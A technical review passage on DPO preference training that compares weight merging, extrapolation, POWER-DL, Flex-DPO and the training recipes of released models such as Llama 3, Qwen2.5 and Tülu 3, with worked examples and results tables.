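Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces one that performs badly. A network's hidden units have no fixed order, so two networks can compute the same function with their units arranged differently, and averaging them mixes unrelated units. *Agentic-VLA* (2026), a study of robot-control models, attributes the success of its averaging to a shared starting point and small changes from it. DPO normally meets both conditions, since it starts from the SFT weights and uses a low learning rate. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) relies on the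 same regularity, called linear mode connectivity. When models are fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network, interpolating linearly between their weights often gives models that also perform well.

When the weights change only a little, the model's logits (the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities) change roughly in proportion. A fraction λ of the weight change then produces about a fraction λ of the logit change. In the three-answer example, this makes the merged policy a weighted geometric average of its parents, rescaled to sum to one:

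π_λ ∝ π₀^(1−λ) × π^λ

Applied to P1, the formula gives:

| λ | A (rejected) | B (chosen) | C (never compared) | Margin | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 1 (P1) | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 0.93 |

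Halfway back to the supervised weights, the margin has halved and the KL has fallen by more than half, but C still has twice its original share of the probability. Even at λ = 0.2, where the chosen answer is slightly more likely than before training, C receives nearly all the probability that A has lost. Merging makes a bad change smaller but does not correct it, and no value of λ turns P1 into P2.

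The formula also connects merging to β. If the DPO policy were optimal for its β, it would be proportional to π₀ exp(r/β), and the merged policy would be proportional to π₀ exp(λr/β), which is the optimal policy for β/λ. Merging at λ = 0.5 after training at β = 0.1 should therefore resemble training at β = 0.2. The match is only approximate for real models, because training stops short of the optimum and a language model rescales its probabilities at every token rather than once per answer.

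### Evidence on forgetting

Researchers mostly study merging as a way to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of general ability that preference training causes. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) aligned the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Their main method was rejection sampling rather than DPO. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one that a reward model scored highest and fine-tuned on it. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its common-sense reasoning improved and then declined.

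They then compared how well different methods kept those abilities at a given level of reward. Averaging the weights from before and after alignment beat nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, penalties on the distance between the weights, LoRA and training the model to match its old predictions. In separate tests with PPO, averaging also gave a better trade-off than KL penalties at three strengths. Mixing in pre-training text, up to four times as much as the alignment data, worked better than averaging for reading comprehension but worse for common sense and translation.

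If training moved the logits along a straight line, stopping halfway would give the same policy as merging at λ = 0.5. Averaging beat early stopping, so the path is probably not straight. Plausibly, training takes detours, some caused by noise, and averaging the endpoints avoids them. The experiment is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because its main measure of alignment was a reward model's score, which reward hacking would also raise.

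The best ratio differs between layers. Lin and colleagues divided the network's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the eight or so layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the general abilities, and the pattern was the same with DPO and PPO. They argue that early layers compute features every task needs, such as representations of words, so two versions of them complement each other. They therefore propose a separate ratio for each group, chosen to make the averaged model likely to produce the aligned model's highest-scoring answers. Using six or nine groups instead of three worked slightly less well, probably because of overfitting.

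They also applied this version to Zephyr, the DPO model that Tunstall and colleagues trained from Mistral-7B. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9, and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 8% can have a standard error of about one percentage point, so the AlpacaEval 2 gain is uncertain.

Lin and colleagues recommend an average ratio of 0.2, which is the weight on the aligned model according to the paper's formula. They also report that this ratio does not reduce alignment performance, which would be surprising for a model made up mostly of SFT weights. Testing both λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.8 would therefore be sensible.

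### How much of the chat improvement survives

A direct test with DPO comes from Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. They trained three models on UltraFeedback, merged each with its starting point and tested the results on twelve benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, coding and reading. The last row for each model shows their own method, OnDARE, which acts during training:

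| Model | Version | Skills average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Before DPO | 41.8 | 4.37 | 4.0% |
| | DPO | 41.8 | 4.59 | 4.8% |
| | DPO, then merged | 42.0 | 4.56 | 3.8% |
| | OnDARE | 42.3 | 4.83 | 4.8% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Before DPO | 57.3 | 6.97 | 10.7% |
| | DPO | 58.4 | 7.18 | 11.7% |
| | DPO, then merged | 58.2 | 6.90 | 10.0% |
| | OnDARE | 59.5 | 7.30 | 11.9% |
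| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before DPO | 57.7 | 7.97 | 22.9% |
| | DPO | 58.0 | 8.04 | 24.1% |
| | DPO, then merged | 56.8 | 8.15 | 24.1% |
| | OnDARE | 59.3 | 8.23 | 25.7% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that merging after training restores abilities but gives up much of the improvement in chat. The Qwen results clearly support the loss in chat, since merging removed the whole gain on AlpacaEval 2. The evidence for restored abilities is weaker, because DPO had not lowered any model's average skills score and there was little to restore. Merging did repair some individual losses. For example, the 1.8B model's score on agent tasks fell from 70.8 to 67.5 with DPO and returned to 70.5 after merging. Merging had the opposite effect on Llama, which kept its chat scores but lost 1.2 points on skills.

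### Merging at every training step

Because a single merge can only trade one finished model against another, Lu and colleagues move the merging into the optimiser. Let τ be the SFT update, meaning the SFT weights minus the pre-trained weights. Each step of OnDARE then works as follows:

1. Compute the weight change u that AdamW would make to lower the DPO loss.
2. Keep each entry of u with probability p and set the rest to zero.
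3. Thin out τ in the same way.
4. Add (1 − α) times the thinned u and α times the thinned τ to the current weights.

A second version, OnTIES, keeps the largest entries instead of random ones. Where u and τ would move a weight in opposite directions, it uses only the larger change.

At each step, the method pushes the weights slightly further in the direction in which SFT had already moved them, however far DPO has gone. Despite its name, it does not average the policy with the SFT model. A true merge at each step would also pull the weights back more strongly the further they had moved, but the researchers found this unstable and removed the pull. At α = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which gave the best skills average, a thousand steps add at most 0.05% of the SFT update. Much larger values of α made training unstable, and the worst setting in the sweep ended with an MT-Bench score of 1.00, the lowest possible.

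Some of the benefit may come from dropping entries of u. ChildTuning, an older method that drops gradients without adding an SFT term, raised Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.0 point over ordinary DPO, compared with 1.6 for OnDARE. Both online methods remained stable when they discarded 99.95% of each update. But OnDARE doesn't scale up the remaining entries, so discarding most of the update also shrinks the average step, much as a lower learning rate would.

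Merging less often weakened the effect. As the interval between merges of the 1.8B model's accumulated changes grew from 5 to 200 steps, MT-Bench scores fell towards those of ordinary DPO. The skills average declined less.

The most informative comparison for regularisation varied β on Qwen1.5-7B. With ordinary AdamW, raising β improved the skills average and lowered the chat scores, the same trade-off as merging after training. At β = 0.1, AdamW and OnTIES performed about equally well. Below that, OnTIES kept more of the model's skills, and at β = 0.001 its MT-Bench score was above 6.9, while AdamW's had fallen to 6.25. Online merging thus protects a model when β is too low to do so, but at β = 0.001 it produced no clear gain, since the model had scored 6.97 before DPO.

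Online merging needs memory for a copy of τ. It also doesn't work with LoRA unless SFT used LoRA too.

### Training SFT and DPO in parallel

Merging a DPO model with its own starting point can only shrink the change that DPO made, while merging it with a model that learned something else can also alter the direction of that change. Suppose a separate SFT run changes the reference model's probabilities to 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. Averaging its logits with P1's gives probabilities of 0.08, 0.39 and 0.53. C is still too likely, but B is more likely than under the reference model.

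In *PAFT*, Pentyala, Wang and colleagues (2024) train one LoRA adapter with SFT and another with DPO, both from the same pre-trained model, and then merge the two. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, credits this separate training with avoiding interference between the two objectives, but it only postpones the interference until the merge.

Two updates interfere when they change the same weights. Suppose SFT usefully raises a weight by 0.010, and DPO lowers it by 0.002 without any benefit. Averaging the two raises the weight by only 0.004, which loses most of SFT's change. If the DPO update were sparse, with most entries near zero, its change to this weight would probably be zero and the average would be 0.005. The merging method TIES does better by keeping only the largest entries of each update, choosing the dominant sign for each weight, and averaging only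 the remaining entries with that sign. In the sparse case, it preserves the full 0.010.

Pentyala and colleagues found that DPO updates were already sparse but SFT updates were not. They therefore added an L1 penalty to SFT, proportional to the sum of the absolute weight changes, which brought more than 90% of the entries close to zero. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

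| | Mistral-7B: ordinary SFT | sparse SFT | Llama-3-8B: ordinary SFT | sparse SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 60.7 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.5 | 63.9 | 58.8 | 58.9 |
| Parallel, plain average | 64.2 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 65.2 |
| Parallel, sum of the two updates | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.8 | 66.3 |
| Parallel, TIES | 58.9 | 65.2 | 61.1 | 66.0 |

Parallel training with a suitable merge beat the usual sequential training for both models, by a wide margin for Llama. Plain averaging did slightly worse with sparsity, so the paper's claim that sparsity helps with every merging method is wrong. Sparsity made a large difference only for TIES and a variant of it, both of which performed badly with ordinary SFT.

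For Mistral, the best merge scored 1.9 points higher than DPO alone. Nearly all of this gain came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 45.0 to 54.5, while the mathematics score fell slightly. The main comparison also measures general skills, not chat quality, so it doesn't show whether parallel training prevents over-optimisation.

### Why DPO changes so few weights

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, offer an explanation for the sparse updates. The DPO gradient subtracts the rejected answer's gradient from the chosen one's. The two answers often share many tokens, especially near the beginning, and the contributions of those tokens largely cancel. SFT uses only the chosen answer, so nothing cancels. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in a typical DPO gradient were near zero,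 compared with 4–20% for SFT.

Each pair contributes less to the updates as its margin grows, so a small share of hard pairs also comes to dominate later in training. Sasaki and Sato added up σ(−βΔ) over training for each of 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After one epoch, the top tenth of pairs accounted for about 11% of the total, close to an even share. After three epochs, their share was 52% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 44% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. If many of the hard pairs are mislabelled, those labels strongly influence the final weights.

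The researchers measured interference in two sizes of GPT-2 by comparing the update for one preference task with the average gradient for another. They report 11 to 35 times less interference for DPO than for SFT. These ratios are hard to interpret because the DPO gradients include the factor β and the SFT gradients do not. At β = 0.1, that factor alone would produce a tenfold reduction. The overlap between the two tasks' most strongly affected weights is more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on scale. It was 11–25% for DPO and 49–68% for SFT. In merging tests on the larger GPT-2, DPO models also lost between a quarter and a half as much performance as SFT models.

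The theory assumes that the network behaves almost linearly around its starting point, and the cancellation depends on answers that overlap. But Razin and colleagues found that similar pairs caused the most likelihood displacement, so a sparse update may be easy to merge and still move probability to the wrong answers.

### Merging across runs and rounds

Averaging the weights of several DPO runs should reduce the effect of each run's mistakes, since repeated runs move probability to different answers outside the data. *Rewarded soups* (2023) suggests that weight averaging regularises by reducing variance. In the earlier PEPO example, averaging the two models' logits raises the probability of the good answer B from 0.30 to 0.56. PEPO raises it further, to 0.88, but averaging the weights leaves only one model to run.

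WARP combines averaging over runs with a return towards the starting point. Ramé and colleagues designed it for reinforcement learning with a reward model, and each round has three stages:

1. Train several policies separately from the same starting weights. Each has a KL penalty towards a moving average of its own past weights, not towards the fixed SFT model. The average moves 1% of the way to the current weights at every step.
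2. Merge the policies by spherical interpolation, which preserves the length of their updates. The plain average of two equally long updates at right angles is only 71% as long as either.
3. Move the result part of the way back to the round's starting weights, and start the next round from there.

Moving back can do more in reinforcement learning than after DPO. Halfway back from P1, the policy still gives C 62% of the time. Reinforcement learning would then sample C and lower its probability if the reward model scored it badly, whereas another DPO run on the same pairs would provide no information about C. Ramé and colleagues report that WARP gave Gemma 7B higher rewards at the same KL than other methods did. However, the reward model's scores are weak evidence against reward hacking. Each round of WARP also requires several reinforcement-learning runs.

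*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) applies merging to repeated rounds of DPO. Each round normally uses the previous round's policy as the reference model, so an error in one round becomes part of the next round's starting point. TPMM-DPO instead uses a weighted average of all the policies so far as the reference model. It learns the weights by minimising a preference loss, with a bonus for spreading them over several policies.

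They trained Llama-3.2-3B on Anthropic's helpfulness data with 10% of the labels deliberately reversed, and GPT-4.1-nano compared the answers with the SFT model's:

| Reference model | Win rate after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Plain average of policies | 56.8% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Learned average of policies | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |

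Both averages prevented the decline in the third round. Without the bonus, the learned weights collapsed onto a single policy, and the third-round win rate was 63.0%, no better than with a plain average. The preference loss alone was again a poor predictor of quality.

Fu and Xue attribute the gains to less accumulated label noise, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the learned average still raised the third-round win rate from 63.9% to 70.8% with no labels reversed. Reversing half the labels removes all the information in them, and the two methods were then almost equal, at 50.1% and 49.0%. With 70% reversed, both models were worse than the SFT model.

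### Going past the tuned model

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, recommend the opposite of averaging. Their method, ExPO, continues in the direction from the SFT model to the tuned one:

θ = θ_DPO + α(θ_DPO − θ_SFT)

Extrapolation uses the merging formula with λ = 1 + α. For a small α, the change in quality is approximately α times the slope of quality in the direction from the supervised weights to the tuned ones. So extrapolation helps if quality is still rising at the end of training, and hurts if it has already peaked.

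They tested twelve public models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning, choosing α between 0.1 and 0.5 for each. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose for all twelve, by 0.3 to 4.5 points. This suggests that many released models had not reached the peak, at least as measured by chat judges.

A controlled experiment trained the Zephyr SFT model with DPO on different shares of UltraFeedback. The SFT model's length-adjusted win rate was 8.7%:

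| Share of the data | DPO | DPO with ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

Extrapolating from a model trained on 20% of the data beat ordinary training on all of it. The gain was much smaller with 40% of the data, so more data doesn't always give a better direction for extrapolation.

Extrapolation magnifies whatever training changed, including unwanted changes. Zheng and colleagues warn that it can amplify length bias, and their results fit this. For InternLM2-20B, the ordinary win rate rose by 10.1 points, but the length-adjusted win rate rose by only 2.4. When α = 0.5 is applied to P1, the chosen answer's probability falls to 7% (last row of the first table).

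### Choosing λ

It can be hard to tell which side of the peak a model is on. Averaging Zephyr with its SFT model raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 1.2 points in Lin and colleagues' tests, but moving it away from the same SFT model raised the win rate by 0.9 points in Zheng and colleagues' tests. The two groups' scores for the unmodified model, 8.1% and 10.2%, differ by more than either gain.

The usual training statistics cannot settle the question. If merging multiplies every margin by λ, ranking accuracy is the same at every positive λ, because no margin changes sign. Validation loss does change, but it can be lowest at the wrong λ. In the earlier example of a model that ranks 80% of held-out pairs correctly, with margins of 10 and −10 at β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at λ = 1.39, even if the model's answers are already getting worse.

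Developers therefore have to generate and judge answers at several values of λ, and test any skills they want to keep. Zheng and colleagues chose α with a reward model that had not been used in training or labelling for any of the twelve models, which reduces the risk of selecting for the same errors that were exploited in training. If quality falls as soon as λ rises above zero, the direction of the weight change is bad, and the developer needs different pairs or a different loss.

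## Remedies compared and combined

Most papers on a remedy compare it with plain DPO and a few other methods. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, test thirteen existing methods alongside their own on the same data. They also prove that many well-known methods can fail on problems with only three possible answers.

### Bad answers that win by luck, good answers that lose by luck

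Suppose A and B are good answers, each with a reward of 1, and C is a bad one with a reward of 0. The starting policy gives A and B a probability of 42% each and C 16%. Each of the N comparisons in a dataset has a 1/N chance of being between A and C, and is otherwise between A and B. The chance that C appears exactly once is at least 37%, and under the Bradley-Terry model C wins that comparison 27% of the time. So in about one dataset in ten, the only evidence about C is a win over A.

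DPO then raises C's probability as far as it can. The example limits the scores behind the softmax to between 0 and 1, so C ends up at 33% and the average reward falls from 0.84 to 0.67. The value of β makes no difference, because when a pair has only one label, a larger margin always lowers the loss. Rashidinejad and Tian call this Type I reward hacking. They prove that it affects DPO, IPO and SimPO at every setting, in this example or a close variant, and χPO at any β up to 1/3. χPO's guarantee doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the answers in the data came from the reference model.

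A supervised loss on the chosen answers prevents this failure. C won one comparison and the good answers won all the rest, so raising C's probability takes probability from answers the annotators chose far more often. The single misleading label makes up only 1/N of the preference loss, so a small supervised weight is enough. For DPO with a supervised term, the same calculation gives a weight of about 5β/N.

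Type II reward hacking occurs when a good answer that already has high probability under the policy appears in few comparisons and loses them by chance, so training lowers its probability. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can happen with DPO and SimPO at every setting, and with IPO and χPO when their regularisation parameter is at most 1. Adding a supervised term to DPO doesn't help, because no annotator chose the good answer and the term raises the probability of competing answers.

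In the proofs, C becomes rarer as the dataset grows, so it appears about once however large N is. If C's share of the comparisons stayed fixed, more data would correct the error. But in preference data for language models, almost every answer appears in only one comparison, so a single unlucky label can matter there too.

### POWER-DL against the other remedies

Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER, starts from the same kind of game against an imaginary opponent that justifies SFT anchoring. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, weighted so that long answers count for less. If ℓ(y) is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, the loss for a pair is

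−log σ(β[ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁻) + 1/|y⁺| − 1/|y⁻|]) − ηβℓ(y⁺)

The 1/|y| terms are tiny, differing by 0.005 between answers of 100 and 200 tokens. In practice, POWER is close to SimPO with the fixed target margin removed and a small supervised term added. It has no reference model, and it still suffers from Type II hacking.

The full method, POWER-DL, adds dynamic labels. Each pair has a label l that starts at 1, and the loss is l times the ordinary loss plus (1 − l) times the loss with the two answers swapped. After each step, l moves a fraction γ of the way towards the policy's estimate of the chance that the chosen answer is better. If that estimate is 60%, the label moves from 1 towards 0.6, and at β = 1 the pair's gradient is zero once the label reaches 0.6.

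In a simplified model, Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the policy's preferences stay near their initial values on rarely compared pairs and converge to the preferences in the data on frequently compared ones. This distinction is less useful for language models, because nearly all pairs in a typical dataset are equally rare. Any extra influence a pair has must come from similar pairs that change the weights in the same direction.

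They tested the methods with Llama-3-8B on about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 and about 61,000 from UltraFeedback. In the "base" settings, they fine-tuned the base model themselves and used the datasets' existing answers. In the "instruct" settings, they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sampled its own answers and ranked them with a reward model. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and, for HelpSteer2, the average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following:

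| | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct | Skills, HelpSteer2 base | Skills, HelpSteer2 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% | 53.5 | 62.5 |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% | 53.7 | 63.0 |
| DPO with supervised term | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% | 56.2 | 60.8 |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% | 55.3 | 62.7 |
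| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 54.0 | 62.3 |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% | 56.1 | 63.0 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% | 56.3 | 63.2 |

(The paper's skills scores for UltraFeedback are unreliable, because it prints identical rows for POWER-DL and another method.)

POWER-DL had the highest length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings, but other methods beat it on some measures. In the HelpSteer2 instruct setting, χPO scored 35.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, while POWER-DL scored 34.8%. In the UltraFeedback instruct setting, five methods had a higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate than POWER-DL before the length adjustment.

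Part of POWER-DL's lead over DPO has little to do with unreliable labels. On HelpSteer2 base, POWER-DL beat DPO by 13.0 points, but SimPO, which has neither a supervised term nor dynamic labels, beat DPO by 6.8. Dynamic labels added about 2 to 4 points in every setting, which is the clearest evidence for them.

χPO did much worse than DPO in both base settings and slightly better in both instruct settings. This fits its guarantee, since only in the instruct settings did the starting model write the answers. A supervised term lowered DPO's win rate in three of the four settings.

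POWER-DL's advantage over DPO also grew over repeated rounds of training on fresh samples. After one round, POWER-DL had a length-adjusted win rate of 41.4%, compared with 40.0% for DPO. After three rounds, the rates were 46.6% and 42.4%.

### Pushing less on the rejected answer

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, trace DPO's problems to how it treats rejected answers. In their account, the probability of the rejected answer drops drastically, training degenerates into suppressing that answer, and the lost probability spreads to answers outside the data.

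They compare the gradients of the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen answer, y⁺, and the rejected answer, y⁻. The gradient for the rejected answer is π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) times as large as the one for the chosen answer. If the chosen answer has probability 0.1 and the rejected answer 0.001, it is 100 times as large, and it grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

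This imbalance depends on the choice of variable. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are always equal in size and opposite in sign, and Yan and colleagues find in an appendix that the token-level gradients are on the same scale. They also argue that reward models avoid the problem because their gradients with respect to the two rewards are balanced, but DPO's gradients with respect to its two implicit rewards are balanced too. A more important difference is that a reward model can lower one score without changing the others, whereas in DPO probability taken from one answer must go to others.

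The toy experiment shows the dispersion directly. A small three-layer network chooses among ten answers to each of four prompts. Four answers are chosen, four are rejected, and two never appear in the data. Early in training, the chosen answers gain probability and the rejected ones lose it. Later, both groups lose probability to the two unseen answers. The dispersion is mildest when the chosen and rejected answers all start with a probability of 0.12, as if the model had written them, and stronger when some start at 0.02. Training lasts up to 2,000 passes over the data, so the experiment exaggerates what happens in a typical run of one pass.

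Yan and colleagues then varied the source of the pairs in real mathematics training. They used two Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters, and GPT-4 marked the solutions. The table shows the share with full marks, and the change in the chosen answers' log-probability per token for the 13B model:

| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | 13B, full marks | 33B, full marks | 13B, change in chosen log-probability |
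|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 32.2% | 44.5% | |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1% | 47.5% | −0.05 |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9% | 44.2% | +0.05 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Older Qwen model | 28.3% | 44.5% | +0.07 |
| Dataset solutions | Older Qwen model | 26.8% | 46.6% | +0.09 |

The 13B model performed best after training on the only preference pairs that made the chosen answers less probable, and worst after training on the pairs that raised their probability most. A developer who selected a model by that log-probability alone would have picked the worst one. When the two answers in a pair came from different sources, the model could probably lower its loss by learning differences in style, which would not improve its mathematics.

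As a remedy, Yan and colleagues propose Flex-DPO, which gives the two answers separate coefficients:

−log σ(β⁺ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β⁻ log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)))

With β⁺ = 0.1 and β⁻ = 0.08, the loss is 0.61 for P1 and 0.60 for P2, so it only slightly favours P2, the better policy. Dutulescu and colleagues' control run, which weighted all rejected tokens equally, used the same kind of loss with a larger difference between the coefficients.

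In the mathematics tests, Flex-DPO's advantage was too small to be convincing. With pairs from Baichuan2-33B, the 33B model got full marks on 47.9% of problems with Flex-DPO, 47.6% with IPO, 47.5% with DPO and 46.9% with SLiC. Changing the source of the pairs made a difference of 3.3 points. On Chinese poetry, results improved as β⁻ fell from 0.1 to about 0.08, then got worse as it fell further. Yan and colleagues suspect that a very low β⁻ makes the method behave like SFT.

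They also report encouraging results for a supervised term in the toy model but give no scores for language models.

A final experiment compared plain DPO with PPO on writing tasks with strict rules. PPO scored higher on six of seven criteria. For poems, DPO was slightly better at getting the number of lines right (0.93 against 0.91), but PPO was better at tone patterns (0.82 against 0.75) and titles (1.00 against 0.78). PPO samples its own poems during training, so it can correct errors that never appear in a fixed dataset. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap a regularised version of DPO would close.

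### What a fair comparison needs

Ahrabian and colleagues criticise papers that tune a new method thoroughly but compare it with a baseline at default settings. Their sweep took about 86,000 GPU hours and covered DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, which divides each answer's log ratio by its number of tokens. At their best settings, the three methods performed almost equally well. The best SimPO model beat the best DPO model in 51.1% of direct comparisons and lost in 47.5%.

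The methods differed more in how easily a developer could find a good setting. DPO's results dropped sharply from its best setting to its 75th-percentile setting, while the other two methods' results dropped less. A developer who can do only a few runs learns more from the typical result than from the best one.

Every method should also get a similar number of tuning attempts, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. At each learning rate and number of epochs, Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 settings of SimPO but only five of DPO. At each learning rate, Rashidinejad and Tian tried 16 settings of POWER-DL and five of DPO. They then selected models by accuracy at ranking held-out pairs, which is a poor guide to the quality of answers. Mahadik and colleagues' sweep showed that tuning can easily matter more than the choice of method.

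Plotting quality against reverse KL, estimated from the policy's own samples, helps to show whether a remedy improves training or merely stops it sooner, which a single score per method cannot do. A remedy whose results lie above DPO's curve gets more quality at the same KL, but if they lie on the curve, a shorter run or a higher β might have done as well. At its best setting, length-normalised DPO had a slightly higher win rate than DPO and a 26% lower KL, which suggests a real improvement.

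A low KL can mean that preference training taught the model little. Among the top 10% of settings, DPO had the lowest KL of the three methods, which Ahrabian and colleagues attribute to DPO runs that had learned little beyond the SFT model.

Chat quality and other abilities need separate tests. In Rashidinejad and Tian's HelpSteer2 base setting, adding a supervised term to DPO hardly changed the AlpacaEval 2 result but raised accuracy on school mathematics from 32.5% to 42.1%, a benefit that a test of chat alone would have missed. In the instruct setting, the same term worsened both chat quality and average skill scores, so remedies also need testing on more than one starting model.

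### How released models combine remedies

Developers often combine remedies, although there is little evidence on whether their benefits add up. A remedy that improves scores with one preference loss can also lower some scores with another. Lu and colleagues tried their online merging optimisers with two other losses on Qwen1.5-7B. With KTO, which learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad, the OnTIES version raised the skills average from 58.3 to 59.3 and the MT-Bench score from 7.18 to 7.42. With IPO, it raised the MT-Bench score from 7.06 to 7.34 but lowered the skills average from 58.1 to 57.3.

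Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding a supervised term to DPO to preserve formatting and stop the chosen answers from losing probability. Meta also removed formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss tries to raise and lower their probability at the same time. Meta found that this could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. Most of the pairs came from the best models of previous rounds, which kept the answers close to what the policy would write. Meta then averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

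Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives a similar reason for its supervised term. During DPO, chosen and rejected answers both became less likely, and gains on one benchmark often came with losses on another. Nvidia used a reward model to select good chosen answers, so that the supervised term would not teach the model to imitate poor ones. Nvidia then ran three rounds of reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), which sets a larger target margin when the reward model scores the two answers further apart. This avoids pushing hard against rejected answers that are nearly as good as the chosen ones.

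Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes an offline training stage followed by an online one. The offline stage used DPO to teach skills that a reward model has trouble judging, such as reasoning and factuality. It ran for one epoch with Lu and colleagues' online merging optimiser. The online stage then used reinforcement learning to improve qualities that a reward model can detect, such as helpfulness and conciseness.

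The Allen Institute for AI chose length-normalised DPO for Tülu 3 in 2024 after comparing it with other losses. For SmolLM3 (2025), Hugging Face used anchored preference optimisation (APO), a variant of DPO that it considers more stable. A training stage before APO had weakened the model's handling of long texts, so Hugging Face averaged several APO checkpoints and merged the result with an earlier checkpoint that still handled them well.

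The table summarises these recipes. Ranges are the values developers searched, and a blank cell means the main report gives no value or describes no such step.

| Model | Preference loss | Learning rate | β | Supervised weight | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | DPO without formatting tokens | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 0.2 | Average of several runs |
| Nemotron-4 340B, first stage | DPO | 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | |
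| Nemotron-4 340B, later rounds | RPO | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 to 1 | 10⁻⁵ | |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | | | Online, during training |
| Tülu 3 8B | Length-normalised DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | | |
| Tülu 3 70B | Length-normalised DPO | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | | |
| SmolLM3 | APO | | | | 90% APO average, 10% earlier checkpoint |

Values of β are not comparable across losses. For a 500-token answer, Tülu 3's length-normalised β of 5 corresponds to 0.01 in ordinary DPO, a tenth of Llama 3's value.

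The supervised weights need the same care. Llama 3's supervised term follows Pang and colleagues, who divide theirs by the answer's length. If Meta did the same, a weight of 0.2 on a 200-token answer makes the supervised gradient 2% as strong as DPO's gradient at the start of training. The supervised gradient becomes the stronger of the two once the margin reaches about 46, so it mostly acts late in training.

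*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trains Qwen3.5-4B with length-normalised DPO, a β of 0.5 and a supervised weight of 0.5. If both terms are averages per token, the supervised gradient on the chosen answer is twice as strong as the preference gradient from the first step, so the supervised term dominates. It plays only a minor part in the other recipe, although the weights look similar. The 2026 run uses a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times that of Tülu 3 8B, but trains only a small LoRA adapter and stops after 180 steps of eight pairs each.

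A supervised term could be harmful in a setup like that of Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute released in 2025. Its developers took chosen answers from a strong model and rejected ones from a much weaker model, and trained with length-normalised DPO. Further supervised training on the chosen answers alone made the model worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it, because the useful information was in the difference between the two answers.
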